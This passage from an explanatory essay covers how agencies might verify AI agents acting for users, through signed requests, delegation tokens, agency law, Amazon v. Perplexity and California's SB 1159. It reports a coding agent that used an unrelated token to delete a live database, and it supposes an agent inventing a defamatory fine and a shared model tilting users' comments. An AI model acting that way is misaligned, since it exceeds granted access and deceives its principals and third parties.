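The signature covers the agency's address, so another website that receives a signed request cannot reuse it at the agency. The signature's short lifetime also limits copying. But in this basic form, the signature does not cover the text of the comment. To cover the text, the agency would have to require Harbor to sign a hash of it as well.

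The charter excludes end-user authentication from its scope. The agency can therefore use a valid signature to confirm that the request came from somebody who holds Harbor's key, but not to determine whether Maria exists, what she asked for, or whether it has already counted her. If a public-affairs firm opened an account with Harbor and had its agent submit 20,000 comments under residents' names, all 20,000 requests could carry valid signatures, though the agency would know to contact Harbor.

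A web standard can sensibly leave identifying the user to other systems. A search engine's crawler has no user to identify, and many people would object if their software identified them to every site they visited. But the agency would still need a delegation token to verify Maria's permission and a per-docket code for the count.

Three other exclusions matter for public bodies. The group will not devise ways to distinguish bots that don't sign from ordinary visitors, so a missing signature is not evidence that a visitor is human. It will not track or assign reputations, so each agency must judge Harbor's for itself. It also excludes programming interfaces, so an agency that accepts comments through one would need another way to authenticate the sender.

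The IETF approved the charter on 23 October 2025. The group aimed to submit its technical specifications for approval by April 2026 and its operational guidance by August.

### Self-hosted agents, copied keys and registries

Suppose Maria's nephew runs a free, open-source agent for her on his laptop. No company operates it, so no company can sign its requests. He could register a domain name and publish a key there, since the planned standard identifies bots by domain name, hostname or web address. But this is a lot to ask of someone who only wants to help his aunt comment on a rule, and the agency would not recognize his domain.

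Chan and colleagues warn that people who run their own agents could lose access to services or have to switch to a commercial provider. They suggest that agent IDs could be issued by a service similar to Let's Encrypt, which automated the issuing of the certificates that websites need for secure connections. This would make signing easy for everyone, including dishonest operators, since a certificate only shows who controls a domain and one firm can register a hundred domains.

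Keys can also leak. If Harbor built one private key into the app on every customer's phone, someone could extract it and sign as Harbor. Harbor could keep the key on its own servers, but then an agent running on Maria's phone would need those servers to sign each request. Giving each instance its own key would limit the damage from a theft but reduce privacy somewhat. Users might also lend their IDs to others. Chan and colleagues note that a borrower could ruin an ID's reputation, which gives people some reason to refuse. They also warn that a stolen ID could lead to accusations against an innocent user, and advise investigators never to treat an ID as the only evidence.

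Ordinary software should do the check. If the air agency put an AI agent in charge of intake, and that agent could skip verification when a visiting agent gave a plausible excuse, requiring a valid signature would do little good.

An agency that can't assess every operator will be tempted to rely on somebody else's list of approved agents. The organization that keeps the list would have considerable power over who can use public services. Large vendors could easily get on such a list because they have compliance staff and an established reputation, while the nephew has neither. The draft charter for Web Bot Auth warned against creating new "choke points" around the identity of software other than browsers. The approved version uses milder language about avoiding "architectural bottlenecks", but still requires the group to address effects on the web's openness.

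Blockchain developers have proposed registries that no single company controls. *Toward Web 4.0* describes ERC-8004, a proposed standard with separate registries for agents' identities, their reputations and checks on their work. Another proposal, ERC-8126, lets agents register themselves and gives each a risk score from 0 to 100. Of the 13 such standards that deal directly with AI agents, only two are final. Open registration would help the nephew, but also any firm that wants a fresh identity after every complaint. A risk score could shut people out unfairly if it reflected who uses an agent instead of how the agent behaves.

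A public agency can avoid most of these problems by using signatures to contact operators rather than requiring them for entry. It could accept a key from any domain, give faster service to agents that sign, and limit how quickly unidentified software can submit. Chan and colleagues likewise recommend that services still admit agents without IDs. A strict requirement would also be hard to enforce. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that a service that deals only with agents can insist on an ID, but one that also deals with other visitors will find this harder. On a comment form open to everyone, an agent that hides that it is an agent looks like a person typing, so the requirement would mainly affect agents that comply with it.

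### Amazon v. Perplexity

A platform may refuse to deal with an agent that identifies itself. The leading court case on this question concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account, look for products and buy them. On 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser", identify its agents, and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Amazon sued in November.

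Amazon argues that a business should be able to choose which intermediaries it deals with. It gives the example of food-delivery apps, which work openly with restaurants and let them decline to take part. Perplexity replied that Amazon cares more about showing people ads and sponsored results (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). A website does need some way to stop software that damages it or puts customers' accounts at risk, but a company that earns money from what shoppers see also has a commercial reason to keep out an assistant that ignores its promotions.

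The lawsuit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law that prohibits accessing a computer without authorization, and on a similar California law. Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even if users gave that company their passwords (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). On 9 March 2026 a district judge applied similar reasoning and ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts because Amazon had not authorized the access, regardless of what users had permitted (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold eight days later, before it took effect (Bloomberg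 Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

On appeal, much depended on how the software works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes. Comet runs on the user's own computer. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the browser communicates with Amazon. Perplexity argued that its computers had therefore never entered Amazon's, and that the assistant did everything at the user's direction. Amazon answered that servers that steer an assistant through password-protected pages are not passive.

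The Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity on 4 August and lifted the order. It found that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon with the assistant's help. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges' description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges were also concerned that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for using an agent. EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called the result legally and technically correct.

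The court decided that Perplexity probably needed no authorization under the anti-hacking laws, because Perplexity was not the one gaining access. It did not rule that a user's permission overrides a platform's ban. It left open other claims against the company and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. If Maria has agreed to terms that forbid agents, she may break them by telling her agent to shop there.

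| Situation | Does the user's permission protect the agent's maker? |
|---|---|
| Anti-hacking law, with the agent working through the user's own browser | Probably, under the August ruling |
| Anti-hacking law, with the maker's servers contacting the platform directly | Unclear, and *Power Ventures* favours the platform |
| Terms of service that forbid agents | The court left this open, and the user herself may be in breach |

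The middle row matters because an agent can just as well run on its maker's servers. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use. For now, which computer Maria's agent runs on could decide a case, though it would be odd for her right to use an agent to depend on that. Whether a site requires a login also matters. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that in an earlier case about LinkedIn, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data is not access "without authorization". An agent that reads an open docket therefore faces less legal risk than one that logs in to Maria's benefits account.

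Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The contract question was still undecided at that point.

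Amazon had meanwhile begun to block Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Shoppers who sent Muse to the site saw a message saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see people's passwords. Constantin reported that Amazon also objected to agents bypassing its personalized shopping pages.

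Better credentials could meet some of these objections. If Muse signed its requests, Amazon would know which visits came from it. If Muse presented a delegation token, it would not need a customer's password. But Amazon's commercial objection would remain, and signed requests would make Muse very easy to block, so companies are unlikely to identify their agents voluntarily. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's account, sees no easy answer. He writes that websites need a way to fend off attacks, but that they will overclaim any power the law gives them, and people could face legal trouble for visiting a site without checking its terms.

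### Bot labels on social platforms

Social platforms can also admit automated accounts and label them. Twitter, now X, introduced a label in 2022 that marks an account as automated and shows which account runs it. Discord, a chat service, gives bots a separate type of account with a visible tag, and has long banned people from automating their personal accounts.

Under an X-style label, Maria's agent could post from an account that names her as the person behind it. On Discord, it would have to appear as a bot, so other members would not mistake it for Maria. But she could not use it to post from her own account, even if she had approved every word.

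Both systems depend on operators to declare their bots. A firm that runs sockpuppets can open ordinary accounts without the label, so an unlabeled account may still be automated. A label also doesn't show that the person it names agreed to a particular post.

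## What power of attorney and agency law can supply

Engineers are still working out how Maria could show an agency that somebody acts for her. Lawyers have long handled a version of this problem with the power of attorney, a written or electronic record that gives one person authority to act in another's place. Lawyers call the person or company that receives this authority an agent, but "representative" avoids confusion where software agents are also involved.

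NCCUSL's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) is a model statute that a national commission of lawyers wrote for US states, many of which have adopted it. It covers how to create a delegation and how to get strangers to honour it.

### How a power of attorney works

If Maria wants her nephew to handle matters concerning her house, she must have legal capacity when she signs the power of attorney. A principal's legal limits still apply when a representative acts for him, as DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, so a minor can't escape the limits on his own contracts by sending an adult to make them. Under the Act, a person lacks capacity if, for example, she cannot evaluate information or communicate decisions "even with the use of technological assistance", so Maria's inability to type doesn't mean she lacks capacity.

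Maria signs the document herself or has someone sign her name in her "conscious presence", which usually means within her sight or hearing. An electronic signature is enough. The Act requires neither witnesses nor a notary, although some states require witnesses. If Maria confirms her signature before a notary, however, the law presumes that it is genuine. The rules protecting people who rely on the document apply only if it appears to be notarized.

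Maria can set the scope by choosing from a list of subjects such as real property, taxes and government benefits. Each subject carries broad powers, including filing documents and talking to officials about it. A nephew with authority over her house could probably write to the air agency about a rule on heaters. He could not give away her property or pass his authority to someone else unless the document expressly allowed it.

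The power normally takes effect at once and does not expire with time. It continues if Maria loses capacity, unless the document provides otherwise. It ends when she dies, when she revokes it or when its purpose is complete, but revocation does not affect someone who deals with the nephew in good faith without knowing of it. Signing a second power of attorney does not cancel the first, so two representatives can hold overlapping authority. The sample token for Maria's comment was much narrower than this power.

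Maria can't use the Act to appoint her AI agent, because a representative must be a "person", which includes companies but not software. In principle, she could appoint Harbor, the company that runs the agent.

### Protection for accepting, penalties for refusing

A bank clerk who reads the nephew's document can't tell whether Maria really signed it or whether she has since revoked it. If the clerk can be blamed for accepting a bad document but not for rejecting a good one, refusing is the safest choice. In a survey of lawyers before the Act, 63% reported occasional difficulty getting others to accept powers of attorney, and another 17% reported frequent difficulty.

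Under the Act, someone who accepts a notarized power of attorney in good faith may rely on it even if the signature later proves to be forged, Maria had already revoked it, or the nephew exceeded his authority. Good faith means "honesty in fact", and only actual knowledge of the problem removes the protection. An organization has that knowledge only if the employee handling the transaction does. A clerk with doubts can ask the nephew to certify facts under penalty of perjury, or request a translation or a lawyer's opinion.

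Refusal is also risky for the clerk's employer, which has seven business days to accept the document or ask for one of those extras, and five more to accept the document after receiving the extra. It may not demand its own form instead. If it wrongly refuses, a court can order it to accept the power of attorney and pay the legal fees. Utah Code's *Liability for refusal to accept acknowledged power of attorney* includes the seven-day limit, and Delaware Code's *Liability for refusal to accept acknowledged personal power of attorney* adds liability for damages.

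An organization may still refuse if it knows that the authority has ended, believes in good faith that the power is invalid, or has reported suspected abuse. It may also refuse if it does not have to deal with the principal. A similar rule for AI agents would be unlikely to help Perplexity against Amazon, since a shop can usually turn customers away. A public agency that must take comments from everyone could not refuse on that ground.

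NCCUSL acknowledges that these rules put the risk of an invalid document on the principal. It accepted this because a power of attorney that nobody honours is useless, and the alternative for someone who loses capacity is often guardianship.

### A reliance rule for delegation tokens

An equivalent rule for tokens could borrow the Act's structure but would need different terms.

| Question | Power of attorney | Possible rule for tokens |
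|---|---|---|
| What makes the signature credible? | A notary | An issuer that has checked whose key it is |
| What must the receiving body check? | Very little, unless it knows of a problem | Signature, scope, expiry and current revocation list |
| What may it request if in doubt? | A sworn certificate, a translation or a legal opinion | Confirmation from the principal |
| How quickly must it decide? | Within seven business days | At once for automatic checks, with a few days for confirmation |
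| What happens after a wrongful refusal? | A court order and legal fees | The comment counts as filed on its original date |
| Who bears the risk of forgery? | The principal | Not the person whose name somebody misused |

The token rule should require more checking because the agency's server can look up Maria's token in a moment, whereas a clerk has no central list of revoked powers to consult. The Act's test of actual knowledge would also work badly for automated intake. If no employee handles a comment, none would know anything about it, and the agency could ignore its own revocation list without losing protection.

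The agency could not ask Maria's AI agent for a sworn certificate, because a program can't commit perjury. It would have to ask Maria, or Harbor for facts that only Harbor knows. The agency should state exactly what is wrong with a token, so that Maria can fix a problem such as an expired date before the docket closes. Making the agency pay legal fees would be a weak sanction, since hardly anyone would sue over one comment. Requiring it to restore the comment would help more.

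Forgery requires the biggest change. Suppose the public-affairs firm obtains a credential in the neighbour's name and signs a token with it. An agency that made all the required checks should not have to restart its rulemaking when the fraud is discovered. But it should correct its count and let the neighbour remove the comment at any time, so that the neighbour is not recorded as opposing the clean-air rule.

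### Actual and apparent authority

A power of attorney is only one way to create authority. Under the general law of agency, a casual instruction can be enough. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* reproduces the definitions of two kinds of authority from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law. A representative has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to him, that she wants him to act. He has apparent authority if a third party reasonably believes that the representative is authorized and that belief comes from something the principal did.

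Actual authority includes steps that nobody spelled out. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a manager who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for a courier, although other services cost $100 and $75. He probably has implied authority to do this, given the urgency and the lack of other instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares actual authority to a specification in computer science and notes that representatives often have to act without a complete one. Maria's agent is in the same position when she asks it to support the clean-air rule and lets it choose the reasons.

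Apparent authority protects outsiders only if they are careful. DeMott describes a 2006 case in which Albert Arillotta bought old railcars from the railway company CSX with a cheque for $115,757.36 that bounced. He had used an email address at Recovery Express, a company that shared its offices with his own firm, so CSX sued Recovery Express. The court held that an email address shows some association with a company but not authority to buy railcars for it. Otherwise, a night watchman with a company address could sign the same contracts as the president.

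A web request signed by Harbor is even weaker evidence of Maria's consent, because it comes from Harbor and not from her. The public-affairs firm that writes "on behalf of" the neighbour has neither kind of authority, because he did nothing that could lead the agency to think he had authorized the firm.

A delegation token that Maria signed is much stronger, and it can bind her even if she privately gave her agent other instructions. In a 1917 case that DeMott also discusses, Thomas Edison's record company sent a man to hire singers for recitals but told him to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue. He promised them unconditional payment, as was normal in the music business, and the company had to honour his promise. If Maria tells her agent to comment only after checking with her sister, but signs a token without that condition, the agency could reasonably rely on the token.

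According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals who want to escape liability usually argue either that the person was never their agent or that he exceeded his authority. A token is good evidence on both points, so it can hurt Maria as well as help her.

### Why the law treats a program as a tool

A program cannot have either kind of authority. DeMott, explaining the Restatement's approach, writes that software cannot be a principal or an agent because it cannot hold rights or owe obligations. The law treats it as an instrument of the person who uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine.

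This leaves users more exposed to liability in one respect than if they had hired a person. An employer can sometimes avoid liability when an employee goes on a "frolic" of his own. DeMott points out that a malfunctioning program is not comparable to such an employee, even if neither its designer nor its user anticipated the failure. Maria could not escape responsibility just by showing that her agent did something unexpected.

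The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) takes the same approach. A record is legally attributed to a person if it was her act, and her acts include those of an "electronic agent" she uses. In the official comments' three examples, an order is hers when she types her name on it in an email, when an authorized employee types her name for her, and when her computer sends the order automatically because stocks are low. Under Massachusetts's version of a related provision, *Automated transactions; contracts*, two programs can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did.

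Maria's signature on a token would help prove that a comment was hers, but it would not be conclusive. Under the electronic transactions law, people may prove authorship in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure works. The law does not automatically presume that a signature is genuine because it passed such a procedure, so someone whose key was stolen could still dispute it.

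The statute is also a poor fit for public comments. It covers "transactions" between people who have agreed to deal electronically, including governmental transactions, but not unilateral acts. A benefit application probably qualifies, but a comment on a proposed rule looks more like a unilateral act, so a court could at most apply the statute by analogy. The drafters assumed that software would stay within its preset programming. They foresaw that programs might one day learn and act autonomously, and left courts free to read the definition differently if that happened.

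The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* has a special rule for errors an individual makes when dealing with somebody else's program. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests that this rule may let people undo purchases by AI agents that gave them no chance to correct an error. However, the comments on the Act class a mistake by the program itself as a "system error", which usually falls under the general law of mistake. Maria may be able to use the special rule if she orders 1,000 air filters instead of ten on a shop's automated page, but probably not if her own agent makes the same error.

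### How four systems register representatives

Public bodies rarely rely on general agency law alone. They usually have a form or a register of their own.

| System | Who checks the representative? | How does the principal show consent? | Could software qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tax representation | The IRS, by professional category | She signs Form 2848 or approves a request online | No |
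| US Social Security claims | The agency, by registration | She signs Form SSA-1696 | No |
| California privacy requests | The business that receives the request | She signs a permission, which the business may confirm with her | A company may act and use software |
| Finland's mandate register | The national login system | She logs in and records a mandate | A company may hold a mandate |

On Form 2848, a taxpayer names her representative, lists any acts she does not authorize, and signs. The representative then declares which category makes him eligible. The IRS's *Power of Attorney and Declaration of Representative* specifies that he must be an individual who is eligible to practise before the IRS. The *Instructions for Form 2848* (2021) also describe an online route that records most authorizations in a central file immediately. The rule is looser for a "designee", who can be a business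 but may only receive and inspect tax information. Harbor might qualify to see Maria's records this way, but its software could not argue her case.

The Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, checks the representative before the claimant can appoint him. Under the agency's *Appointment of a Representative* (2025), he must be a registered individual, and the claimant must use the agency's standard form. Unlike most courts, the agency does not require him to be a lawyer, though its *Who may be your representative* lists separate conditions for lawyers and for others. An older version of the agency's *Appointing a Representative* required non-lawyers to sign the form to accept the role. It also rejected claimants' software-generated signatures unless they were made through the agency's own electronic process. An AI agent could help Maria complete the form,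 but it could not register as a representative or accept the appointment.

California comes closest to accepting AI agents. Its privacy regulations let an "authorized agent", which can be a person or a business, ask a company to disclose or delete a consumer's data. The company can demand proof of the consumer's signed permission. It can also ask her to verify her identity or confirm the permission directly, unless the agent holds a power of attorney under state law. Consumer Reports, a non-profit, runs an app called Permission Slip under these rules. The app does much of the work, but Consumer Reports accepts the role of agent, and a company can hold it responsible. The regulations also forbid authorized agents to use the consumer's information for unrelated purposes, which amounts to a narrow duty of loyalty.

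Finland keeps a national register of mandates called Suomi.fi e-Authorizations. A resident logs in with strong electronic identification, such as a bank login, chooses what the mandate covers and names a person or company to act for her. When the representative later logs in to a public service as himself, the service checks the register for a valid mandate. If she cancels the mandate, the change shows up in that check, which solves the revocation problem that paper documents leave open. But the register also gives the state a record of who acts for whom.

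An air agency could combine the last two models. Harbor would register once as a company, and Maria would sign a separate permission for each docket. This would suit people who use commercial agents, but the agency would need another route for the nephew who runs free software on his laptop.

### Where the analogy with human representatives breaks down

These systems work partly because a representative has something to lose. Maria can sue a careless nephew, and the IRS can stop a dishonest adviser from practising. Desai and Riedl argue that this deterrent fails with software, which is not aware of penalties as a person is. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarizes a similar argument by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who doubts that the incentives and enforcement methods used on people will work on AI agents.

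The best answer is to control the software directly and sue the people behind it. Desai and Riedl point out that an AI agent can usually do only what another system's programming interface accepts. Engineers can also make it report to its principal, whereas a person can choose to keep quiet. If the air agency's interface accepts only one comment per token, it blocks a second without any threat of punishment.

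This works only if the agent cannot find another way to get access. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, that ran into a credential problem in April. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. An agent with access to Maria's files might similarly find a password that her delegation token was meant to replace.

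Suing the people behind an agent is also complicated. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. That rules out the excuse that the agent acted on its own, but somebody still has to decide which company or user is responsible. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, while experts warn that existing law may not cover rogue agents. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, considers the gaps in model developers' liability the most important.

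An AI agent can't be sued, and anonymity makes this a bigger problem. When a human representative makes a contract without naming his principal, the law generally holds him to the contract as well, so the other party has a known person to sue. If Maria's AI agent bought something using only an anonymous personhood credential, the seller would have neither her name nor a representative it could sue. With the operator's verified name, the seller would at least know where to start looking. This hardly matters for an ordinary comment, where nobody has to pay or deliver anything.

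#### Loyalty to the user

Harbor may also have interests that conflict with Maria's. It might own shares in a gas company or take money to favour certain arguments. A human representative has a duty of loyalty, so he must put the principal's interests ahead of his own. The power of attorney statute makes loyalty the default but allows some conflicts, since most representatives are relatives who may share property with the principal or expect to inherit from her. By that standard, Harbor could charge Maria a subscription fee, but it could not secretly sell influence over her comments.

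Desai and Riedl find that computer science has no equivalent of this duty, and propose that developers add loyalty and avoiding conflicts of interest to the values they train into models. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that bargain on people's behalf, is one way to measure the result. It records an agent as disloyal if the agent accepts terms worse than its principal's current limit, and separately checks whether the agent stays within its authority and keeps her secrets. Loyalty is easier to score in a negotiation, where the limit may be a price, than in a comment, where disloyalty may be a slight shift in emphasis towards the gas industry.

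Training would not give Maria a legal claim. The law professor Jack Balkin has proposed treating online companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to their users. Lina Khan and David Pozen reply that these duties would clash with those that company directors owe shareholders, especially where profits depend on advertising. That is a serious objection to imposing a general duty on a social network, but a narrower duty on a company that files official documents in someone's name seems more workable. Such a duty could require Harbor to disclose who pays it and to refuse payment from anyone with a stake in the docket.

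#### One system with millions of principals

Maria's nephew represents only her, while Harbor's software may write for a million people on both sides of the same rule. Serving opponents is not necessarily disloyal, since banks and tax advisers do it every day and keep each client's information separate. The harder problem is that a shared model can push many principals in the same direction. If it tips only 2% of 100,000 undecided users towards opposing the rule, it adds 2,000 opponents, none of whom can detect the pattern from a single conversation.

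But a shared system is also easier to test than thousands of human helpers. An auditor could give it the same instructions under many names and compare the comments, and Harbor could correct a fault for everyone at once. A limit on the number of principals makes sense only where the representative has real discretion. Britain lets a voter appoint a proxy to cast her ballot, but nobody may act as proxy for more than four people. The air agency has no reason to limit how many people Harbor's software types comments for, though it has reason not to count 100,000 positions that the software chose.

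#### Acts that a person must perform herself

Some acts are meant to be done by the person themselves. American voters can get help marking a ballot, but they can't appoint somebody to choose for them in a public election. Britain allows proxy voting, which shows that the American rule is a policy choice, though the proxy must be a human being. Shareholders also routinely vote by proxy under company law.

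Oaths are stricter, because a person who swears that a statement is true risks punishment if she lies, and an oath from her AI agent would put nobody at risk in the same way. She has to take the oath herself even when the paperwork is electronic. The comments on the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* describe a clerk who is in the room with a buyer, administers the oath, watches the buyer sign electronically and then signs too. Many states now allow notaries to do this by video, but the person taking the oath still has to appear.

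An AI agent can still do most of the work around such an act. It can explain a sworn form to Maria, fill it in and read it back to her, and leave the oath and signature to her. Public bodies could divide the work on their forms this way instead of excluding agents from the whole process.

### When Maria's agent makes a false statement

Suppose Maria's agent uses the sample token to submit a comment supporting the clean-air rule. In the comment, the agent makes up a claim that a local company, Delmont Heating, was fined for selling dangerous gas heaters. Delmont loses a contract after a customer reads the claim. The comment is within the token's scope because the token doesn't limit what the agent may say.

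| Legal theory | Who would answer to Delmont? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The program is Maria's tool | Maria | She may not have been at fault |
| The program is like a human representative | Maria, for acts within its authority | The law does not recognize it as one |
| Harbor is Maria's representative | Harbor, and possibly Maria | Harbor will probably deny accepting the role |
| Harbor was careless or sold a faulty product | Harbor, and possibly the model's developer | Delmont must prove carelessness or a defect |
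| The words are Harbor's own | Harbor | The comment carries Maria's name |

Under the tool theory, the comment is Maria's, but she is not automatically liable for it. In US defamation law, a private business generally has to show that the speaker was at least negligent. Delmont might succeed if Maria listened to the sentence, had reason to doubt it and approved it anyway. If she had given only standing permission and never heard the text, Delmont would have to argue that relying on the agent was careless in itself. Approving the exact words makes the comment more clearly hers, and may also increase her liability for it. Delmont's case would also be harder if state law specially protected statements made to a government body.

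If a human representative had written the sentence, Delmont could sue him personally and perhaps Maria too. Maria could then claim against him for failing to take reasonable care. Treating the program like a human representative would expose Maria to the same possible claim from Delmont, but she could not recover anything from the program because it has no money and no legal existence. She would be worse off than someone who had hired a person.

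She would be better protected if Harbor were her representative. Harbor would then owe her a duty of care and, by default, a duty of loyalty. Under the power of attorney statute, it could not contract out of liability for dishonesty or reckless indifference to her interests. But software companies normally describe themselves as suppliers, and their terms may place all responsibility on the user. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts might refuse to enforce such sweeping terms as unconscionable. She could also bring a claim that Harbor was careless, or that its product was defective, even if Harbor had not agreed to be her representative.

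A German court took the last approach in the table in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that the court regarded the summaries as an expression of Google's own business and rejected the defence that users could check them. Harbor's position differs because Google publishes its summaries on its own pages, while Harbor's agent writes a comment for someone else to send. Still, Harbor's software invented the fine, and Maria's only part in that was asking for a comment.

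If the agency checked the token, it should not be liable for treating the comment as Maria's. This reliance rule would cover her authorization but not the truth of what she sent, so the agency would still have to verify the alleged fine before acting on it. Once Delmont complained, the agency could attach a correction to the comment.

The fairest result would make Harbor liable for facts its software invented, and Maria liable for falsehoods she supplied or knowingly approved. To divide liability this way, a court would need to know where the sentence came from. A log of the conversation could show this, but Harbor would normally hold the log and might be a defendant. Maria's phone should therefore keep its own copy of her instructions and the text she approved.

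## What agencies accept: human-only, disclosure and delegate rules

An agency has to decide whether to accept Maria's comment long before any court considers who is liable for it. In 2026 California passed a law on how public bodies should treat AI agents, and a committee of the US House of Representatives approved a bill on comments to federal agencies. Neither the law nor the bill gives Maria a way to show that her agent speaks for her.

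### California's SB 1159

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1159 on 30 September 2026. The Governor of California's announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), describes it as a rule that comments at local government meetings must come from "real people, not AI bots". The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces, changes seven laws. It covers much more than local meetings and lets people use AI agents.

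| Law | What it lets people do |
|---|---|
| Public Records Act | Request records from public agencies |
| Legislative Open Records Act | Request the legislature's records |
| Bagley-Keene Open Meeting Act | Attend and address meetings of state bodies |
| Ralph M. Brown Act | Attend and address meetings of local bodies |
| Administrative Procedure Act | Comment on state regulations and take part in agency hearings |
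| California Environmental Quality Act | Comment on environmental reviews of projects |
| California Coastal Act | Take part in planning for the coast |

In these laws, "person", "member of the public" and similar terms include companies and associations but not "artificial intelligence systems, autonomous agents, or robots, whether physical or digital". The Public Records Act section also excludes "other nonhuman entities", which seems to contradict its inclusion of companies as persons. A statement of intent at the start of SB 1159 resolves this by including legally recognized entities.

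Each section then makes an exception that covers Maria. The section does not prohibit a natural person from using AI or an autonomous agent for "the person's own engagement" with an agency if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The exception expressly includes assistive technology, which the law defines as any item or product, including one bought in a shop, that improves the functional capabilities of people with disabilities. An ordinary AI agent could therefore count as assistive technology if Maria uses it because she cannot type.

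The volume limit also applies to assistive technology. One comment on the clean-air rule is clearly within it, but if Maria's agent commented on 30 permits in a month, an official could ask whether an ordinary person comments that often. The law sets no numerical limit. The exception also doesn't mention organizations, so it is unclear how much a charity may do through an agent.

### What a California agency may disregard

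SB 1159 does not expressly allow an agency to disregard a comment or a request, so any such power has to come from the definition of a person. Under the Public Records Act, for example, an agency has ten days to decide whether it must disclose a requested record. If a program sends a request with no person or organization behind it, the agency can now argue that nobody has made a request and the ten days never began. It can't argue this about a request that Maria told her agent to send.

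The legal question is therefore whether the agent has a principal, but the law provides no way to prove that it does. The law only permits agencies to use a "disclosure verification tool" to determine whether AI is present. Large AI developers must offer free tools that recognize audio, images and video from their own systems, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026). Such a tool might expose a fabricated speaker on a video call, a concern of the bill's author, Senator Christopher Cabaldon. The requirement does not cover text, so the tool would not help with an emailed comment. Even reliable detection would not settle the legal question, since Maria is allowed to use AI.

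A separate provision, closer to the problem of consent, forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a natural person submitted information to an agency or appeared before it. This would cover the firm that has a language model write a letter in the neighbour's name, but not a firm whose staff write the letters themselves. The provision also specifies no penalty. The company behind the South Coast emails denies using AI, so a dispute like that one would begin with whether AI wrote the emails rather than with consent.

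### Arguments for and against the law

Cabaldon argued that AI agents could overwhelm agencies with automated requests and comments and drown out residents. Cities and counties supported him, as did the Bay Area's air district, where a newspaper investigation had found letters in the names of residents who never sent them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) lists environmental groups among the early supporters. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) shows no votes against the bill.

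The law's findings also cite AI-written planning objections in the United Kingdom. This appears to refer to Objector, a service advertised as providing "policy-backed objections in minutes". It checks a planning application for grounds to object and writes the letter. A couple in Kent built it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing a conversion near their home. But its customers are real people who want to object, and each would probably qualify for California's exception. A definition of "person" can't reduce the work created when many residents each send one letter.

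Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They objected that officials would have no clear criteria for deciding who is human and would have to question people. The Brown Act lets residents comment at local meetings under an alias. The First Amendment Coalition also feared that a city could call a requester an AI and ignore the request. Both groups said agencies could already contest excessive records requests, and Oakland Privacy added that clerks have long dealt with people who ask for printouts every day or speak on every agenda item.

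These objections predate the exception that the Assembly committee added for people who use AI themselves. The exception addresses the worry that a resident could not use AI to draft a request, but it gives officials no criteria. Its volume limit may also create a new problem for a reporter who sends the same request to every city in the state, because the total is far from ordinary even though each city receives only one request.

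The opponents have the better argument on records, because the burden of a request depends on how much it covers, not on who wrote it. The ban on false representation in comments is worth having, though it should also have covered letters that people write by hand. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found it "not entirely clear what effect this bill will have", since no agency was treating AI systems as people. The law has no urgency clause, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

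### The federal Comment Integrity and Management Act

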